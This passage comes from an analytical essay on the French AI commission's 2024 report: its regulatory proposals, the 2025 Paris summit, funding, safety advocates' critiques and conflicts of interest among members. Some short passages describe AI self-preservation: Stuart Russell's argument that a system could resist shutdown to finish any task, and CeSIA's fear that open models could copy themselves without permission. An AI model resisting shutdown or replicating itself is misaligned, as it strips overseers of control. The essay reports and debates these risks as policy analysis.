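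Oversight by sector regulators suits products with one clear use, but a foundation model doesn't belong to any one sector. If a general-purpose model turned out to be good at writing malware, neither the health regulator nor the financial regulator would be the obvious body to deal with it. The EU's AI Office partly fills this gap by supervising general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, has proposed a French AI authority instead. A single authority could bring scarce specialists together and would be clearly responsible for dangerous models, though it would know less about hospitals than a medical regulator does.

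The commission's phrase also conflates regulators with safety institutes. A regulator enforces the law, whereas a safety institute, such as the one Britain set up in 2023, tests advanced models and advises the government. A country can have both a safety institute and sector regulators, and France soon moved toward this arrangement.

### The Paris summit and what followed

The commission had hoped to lay the foundations of the World AI Organization at the next AI summit, which France hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025. Bouverot organised the summit as President Macron's special envoy, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde sur le sommet de Paris pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle*. Parliament's technology office also prepared for the summit, examining about ten projects for global AI governance in a report that Sabatou co-wrote and making 18 recommendations, five of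 them for France to support there.

France called its event the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "Safety" that Britain had used for its own. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. It praised the earlier safety summits but included safety as one aim among many, alongside access to AI, jobs and the environment. The United States and Britain did not sign. Britain's government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The summit did not create a World AI Organization. The UN's scientific panel has since taken on assessing the evidence, but it can't set binding standards.

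The proposed fund fared better. At the summit, France and its partners launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, with an initial $400 million. It aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years, or $500 million a year, which is close to the annual budget the commission had suggested. Martin Tisné, a member of the commission, led the project.

The argument about decline also remained central to French policy. *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government document by the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle, accompanied a new phase of the national strategy. In it, the prime minister wrote that the sudden arrival of the Chinese company DeepSeek had restarted the AI race, and that France and Europe could not let themselves be left behind.

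Public spending did not match this language. France's public audit court, the Cour des comptes, found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (November 2025) that the state had planned €1.1 billion for the strategy for 2023 to 2025, a third less than first announced, and had used only 35% of the money by 30 June 2025. The planned sum is about €370 million a year, roughly 7% of what the commission wanted. The comparison is rough because the commission also counted chips, health and the modernisation of public services, some of which France funds through other programmes.

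The Cour des comptes reports that France nonetheless rose from 13th to fifth place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. One ranking isn't enough to show whether a country is in decline, but this rise fits poorly with the commission's view that its plan was "necessary" for France to become a leading country in AI. The court mainly complained that AI was spreading too slowly through companies, education and the civil service. It also called for a "realistic" ambition on chips, the commission's second-largest item.

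In early 2025 the government set up INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, with a planned budget of €36 million, more than the €15 million the commission had asked for. INESIA has no legal structure of its own. It is a network of the state cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government team of digital experts. The commission had wanted to put the economy ministry in charge of evaluation, but the ministry shares the leadership of INESIA with the prime minister's defence and national security secretariat.

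That second leader could matter for catastrophic risk, because a security service has more reason than an industry ministry to look for dangerous capabilities. The Cour des comptes lists the use of AI to make new nuclear, biological or chemical weapons among the harms that France must fight. By 30 June 2025, however, the state had committed none of INESIA's €36 million and had not chosen a body to manage the money.

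## The safety advocates' response and the charge of conflict of interest

France's AI safety community numbered about 20 people in mid-2024, according to *Introduction to French AI Policy* (2024) by Lucie Philippon, who had worked with the French government on AI governance since January of that year. Most of the detailed criticism of the commission's chapters on risk came from this community and volunteers close to it. The critics thought the commission had judged the dangers of AI by the models of early 2024. Some attributed this to a conflict of interest, pointing to the companies that employed several of the commission's members.

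### CeSIA and the CGT

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit, started in March 2024, the month the report came out. Its note *Pour une IA française tournée vers l'avenir* ("For a forward-looking French AI") faulted the commission for not anticipating more autonomous systems. Unlike a chatbot's answer, which a person can check before acting on it, an AI agent's actions can do damage before anyone reviews them.

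This criticism is largely right. The commission did recommend "ongoing and ambitious forward-looking work on AI developments", but it left that work to others, and its own chapter on AI smarter than people describes no machine that acts against instructions. Two years later, CIANum, France's official council on AI and digital technology, published *IA agentique*, a report that classifies AI agents by how much they do alone. In one example, an agent collects a bank customer's identity details, another checks them, a third prepares the credit decision, and a human approves the result. CeSIA's worry applies most to the next level, semi-autonomous systems, and to those beyond it, where human approval is no longer built into every decision.

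CeSIA also objects to France's strong support for open models. It fears that future open models could make misuse widespread, weaken control and perhaps copy themselves to other computers without anyone's permission. The commission based its reassurance about open models on the models of its day, so it does not address this concern.

As well as criticising the authorities, CeSIA advised the government on a national body for evaluating AI and held round tables with Mistral, the data protection authority and the state cybersecurity agency. It had eight employees. Its donors included Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on risks from AI.

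The report also drew criticism from UGICT-CGT, the branch of the CGT trade union for engineers, managers and technicians. Before the Paris summit, the wider union called for guarantees against discriminatory bias, especially towards women, and for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, with humans keeping control (CGT, 2025). It also wanted evaluation bodies to check that companies and public services respect citizens' rights. The union was much more concerned with weapons, management software and access to services than with an AI that resists correction. But safety advocates also want independent evaluation and human control, so support for these measures reached well beyond people who worry about extinction.

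The CGT also complained that the summit's organisers had not formally involved French or international unions in designing it, even the part about the future of work. The commission had done slightly better. Its members included a trade unionist from the rival CFDT, and it called social dialogue the "cornerstone" of how France should introduce AI.

### Pause IA's counter-report

Pause IA, a small group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, went much further. Maxime Fournes led the work on *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: Our Fears for France"), whose title plays on the commission's own. Volunteers were already writing it in the summer of 2024, according to a comment one of them left under Philippon's essay. They spent roughly 400 hours on the 96-page document, and 14 experts reviewed it, though the reviewers did not necessarily endorse every sentence.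 The commission had finished its six-month task by then, and its members do not seem to have replied as a group.

Some claims in Pause IA's counter-report are wrong, including the claim that the French Artificial Intelligence Commission left out discriminatory bias. The commission's summary lists "reproduction of stereotypes" first among AI's undesirable side effects and adds that algorithms contribute to inequalities in work and employment. Its chapter on evaluation also discusses discrimination. Pause IA could fairly have said that the commission set aside little money for the problem, since tests for discrimination would have to share €15 million with every other kind of test.

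Pause IA also says that the commission assumed progress in AI would stop. Philippon similarly says that it treated AI's abilities as "a fixed point". The report contradicts both claims. The commission expected machines to surpass people in "many, many areas" and warned readers not to underestimate AI in the long term. It told French companies that the danger of losing their markets would grow as AI systems became "more accessible and more powerful".

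Pause IA probably made this mistake because it did not read the chapter on an AI smarter than people, where the commission made its boldest forecasts. Pause IA does not list that chapter among those it examined, which is a strange omission for a critique about advanced AI. Reading it would have given Pause IA a better argument, about the commission's different time horizons for AI's benefits and for extinction.

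Philippon also overstates the case by writing that the commission dismissed "most risks from AI". The commission took cyberattacks, disinformation, leaks of confidential data and the concentration of power seriously, and it proposed laws, institutions or tests to address some of them. The risks it dismissed were mainly the catastrophic ones.

Pause IA compared the commission's work with four foreign and international documents. One was the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an interim review of the science of general-purpose AI and its risks, published in May 2024, two months after the commission reported. The comparison shows that an expert group could treat the subject more fully at about that time, but the commission can't be blamed for not using a text that did not yet exist. The review was also less alarming than campaigners might have wanted,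 because it reported that experts disagreed deeply about how likely loss of control is.

Pause IA made four demands, including a public debate on AI. The commission had also asked for "ongoing public debates in everyday places", including events it called AI cafés. It wanted people to discuss AI's economic and social effects, whereas Pause IA wanted them to discuss whether companies should build the most powerful systems.

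France has since held a large online consultation, though it did not put Pause IA's question to the public. In 2025 a coalition with partners from business, public institutions and research asked how AI could improve French people's lives while limiting the risks. This question assumed that AI would go ahead. According to the *Dialogue national IA* (2025), 33,922 people took part, submitting 1,025 proposals and casting 102,236 votes, or only about three votes each.

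Removing the errors from the safety advocates' critique leaves three points. The commission drew conclusions about future models from evidence about current ones, hardly considered systems that act by themselves, and had no member who specialised in AI safety. CeSIA's note is more accurate about autonomous systems than the counter-report is in its broader claim about progress. The lack of a safety specialist leads to the charge of conflict of interest.

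### Who had a stake in light regulation

Since 2013, French law has defined a conflict of interest as a situation in which a public interest and another interest interfere with each other in a way that could influence, or appear to influence, someone's impartial performance of a public role. Under this definition, the appearance of influence is enough, so nobody has to prove that a member changed a sentence to please an employer.

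By that standard, the critics have a good case against four of the 15 members. Three of them, LeCun of Meta, Barral of Google and Mensch of Mistral, came from companies that would have had to follow any strict rules on foundation models. The fourth, Cédric O, advised Mistral and held shares in it. The government's published list of members described O only as a consultant and former secretary of state, so it did not show that two members had a stake in Mistral.

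O is the most awkward case. As secretary of state until May 2022, he handled digital policy while EU governments were negotiating the AI Act. In 2023 he campaigned against strict rules in the Act. Philippon writes that O worked to loosen its provisions on general-purpose systems, and that Mistral lobbied to have them removed. The provisions were in dispute by the time the commission began work in September 2023, and the French government sided with Mistral.

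The Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique decides whether former French ministers may take private jobs. In June 2022 it allowed O to set up as a consultant on condition that he did not lobby his former government colleagues for three years. O has said he kept to the rules. But the condition restricted only lobbying and did not stop ministers from inviting him to advise them, as they did when they appointed him to the commission, so he could have obeyed it in full and still had a conflict of interest.

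LeCun and Mensch also signed a letter to President Joe Biden in November 2023, which the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz organised to defend open models. The signatories claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how a model reaches its answers. This was false and still is. Researchers can now trace parts of what happens inside a model, but nobody can fully explain its reasoning. The claim matters because regulators would have less reason to demand outside tests if developers could see exactly what a model is doing. As signatories, LeCun and Mensch may not have thought much about that sentence, but both endorsed a mistaken reassurance about safety a few months before they approved the commission's report.

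Mistral's clearest interest was in the commission's funding proposals. A French developer stood to gain from the proposed tax credit for training AI models, the public guarantees to attract computing centres, and the €10 billion "France & AI" fund. The commission's passages about extinction brought nobody any money directly, though they made light regulation easier to defend.

### The defence

The members sat in a personal capacity, and no company had a formal vote. Bouverot also pointed out that most innovation in AI takes place in private companies. Without anyone from those companies, the commission would have known less about how models work, what they cost and what their developers planned to do next. This is a good reason to hear from them, but the commission heard from hundreds of non-members and could have questioned Meta and Mistral in the same way, without giving their staff a share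 in the final text. The need for expertise is an equally good argument for including a safety researcher.

A better defence is that the commission's report often goes against the interests of large technology companies such as Google and Meta. The commission complains that "the power of certain companies limits the ability of sovereign states to act", names technological concentration as a systemic risk, and includes a chapter on preventing dominant positions. It also asks for binding global standards and for audits.

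Mistral might have had a commercial reason to support measures against American dominance, which help a smaller European competitor. A start-up can also welcome world standards, which would take years to negotiate and would bind its rivals too, while it fights European rules that would arrive sooner. There is also an innocent reason to hold both views, since rules that cover every country don't put anyone at a disadvantage. The text alone can't show which reason mattered more to Mensch or O. It does show that the companies represented on the commission wanted different things, so the whole report can't be explained as the work of "industry".

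Philippon offers another explanation for French policy, one less flattering to the safety advocates. Philippon acknowledges that sceptics had a lot of influence, but attributes France's lack of interest in AI risk to a shortage of prominent people raising the alarm. France had nobody in the role that Geoffrey Hinton played in the English-speaking debate. Philippon thought the government would listen to the arguments, but "barely anybody" had tried to present them. If so, officials may have left safety researchers off the commission mainly because they did not know of any.

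### LeCun's reasons for scepticism

LeCun's opinion deserves attention regardless of his job, because he shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the research that current AI is built on. He has long argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and lack a working model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan.

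One of his arguments is mathematical. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and that the model never finds its way back. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If *e* is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance. Long chains of reasoning should therefore almost always fail.

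The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that every small error is fatal is wrong. Models can notice a mistake and go back, and developers now train them to do so. The argument is less persuasive in late 2026 than it was in 2023, because AI systems have since produced long proofs that would be nearly impossible if models couldn't recover from small errors.

LeCun also argues that text is too narrow a source for general intelligence. In early 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received some 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, around 50 times as much data as the largest language models had been trained on. The estimate may be relevant to how well AI will handle robots and physical tasks, but it is much less relevant to the danger from systems that work through computers, where text and code are enough to do a great deal of harm.

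LeCun's other main argument would still apply if language models kept improving. He holds that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. People want power because they evolved as social animals, he says, and engineers can choose which goals and limits to give machines. He expects AI to become safe the way jet engines did, through years of building, testing and refinement.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered this in a public exchange with LeCun in 2019. He argued that a machine could resist being switched off without any desire for power, because being off would prevent it from completing almost any task. Even a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on. LeCun replied that designers could add other objectives to prevent such behaviour. Their disagreement is therefore about whether engineers can specify the limits correctly and make a very capable system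 keep to them. The comparison with jet engines is reassuring only if early failures are small enough for engineers to learn from them.

### What members have said since

LeCun was still attacking warnings about AI in his last weeks at Meta. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model in a largely automated spying campaign, an American senator called for urgent regulation. LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," meaning companies that want to shape rules to suit themselves. He accused Anthropic of wanting to regulate open models out of existence.

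LeCun left Meta soon afterwards to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a Paris-based company that aims to build systems that learn how the physical world works. Its stated goals include making AI controllable and safe. Meta had benefited when he said that AI was not dangerous. He has kept his view of language models since leaving, which is some evidence that he did not hold it for Meta's sake. But the evidence is weak, because his new company benefits when he says that its competitors' AI is limited. Investors put about $1 billion into it in 2026 on the theory that language models are not enough.

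Mensch has also kept to his view. In 2024 he compared talk of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly everything, to religious belief. In 2025 he said the biggest risk was "deskilling", meaning that people might stop thinking for themselves if they hand too much to AI. The worry is reasonable, and AI makers can discuss it without inviting strict rules about what their models can do.

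Aghion shared the Nobel prize in economics in October 2025 for his work on growth through innovation. He used the occasion to urge Europe not to leave technological leadership to the United States and China. He has also warned that a few dominant companies could keep newcomers out and so waste much of AI's potential for growth. These were also the commission's themes, and Aghion had worked on them for decades before it was formed.

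According to Philippon, Bouverot was mainly concerned about bias and the concentration of power. A few days before the Paris summit, she told members of parliament that the summit had "a clear economic objective", to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, and that France was betting on open source and its own talent, according to the Assemblée nationale.

### Whether interest explains the view, and whether the view is wrong

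Neither of the commission's chairs worked for a company that built foundation models, and both cared more about growth, jobs, bias and sovereignty than about extinction. The commission might well have written the same chapter on fear without members from Meta, Google or Mistral. An economist's habits of thought, the prime minister's brief about competitiveness and the small size of the French safety community could have been enough to produce it. Commercial interest probably made the sceptical view more comfortable to hold. It probably mattered most on open models, where the commission took the position Meta and Mistral wanted and had little evidence for it.

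The charge of conflict of interest doesn't settle whether the sceptics were wrong, since a person with shares in an AI company can still give a sound argument. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had far more money at stake than Mensch did when they signed the statement about extinction, and LeCun accuses such companies of spreading fear to hold back competitors. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, it would refute the claims of both sides. Safety groups also have a financial interest, though a much smaller one, because they depend on donors who care about AI risk.

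A conflict of interest does change how much weight readers should give to what they can't easily check, such as the commission's unsourced claim about cybercriminals and its choice of evidence on open models. Readers had to take these on trust, so it matters that some members had a stake and that no safety specialist was there to object. By contrast, who pays LeCun doesn't affect whether his formula is right, and anyone can test its assumption.

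The government could easily have dealt with much of this by publishing the members' financial interests beside their names and appointing one or two researchers who studied advanced AI's dangers. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* has since raised a similar objection to the European Commission's plan to lighten the AI rules, arguing that it would make providers "judge and party" because they could exempt their own systems from part of the law.
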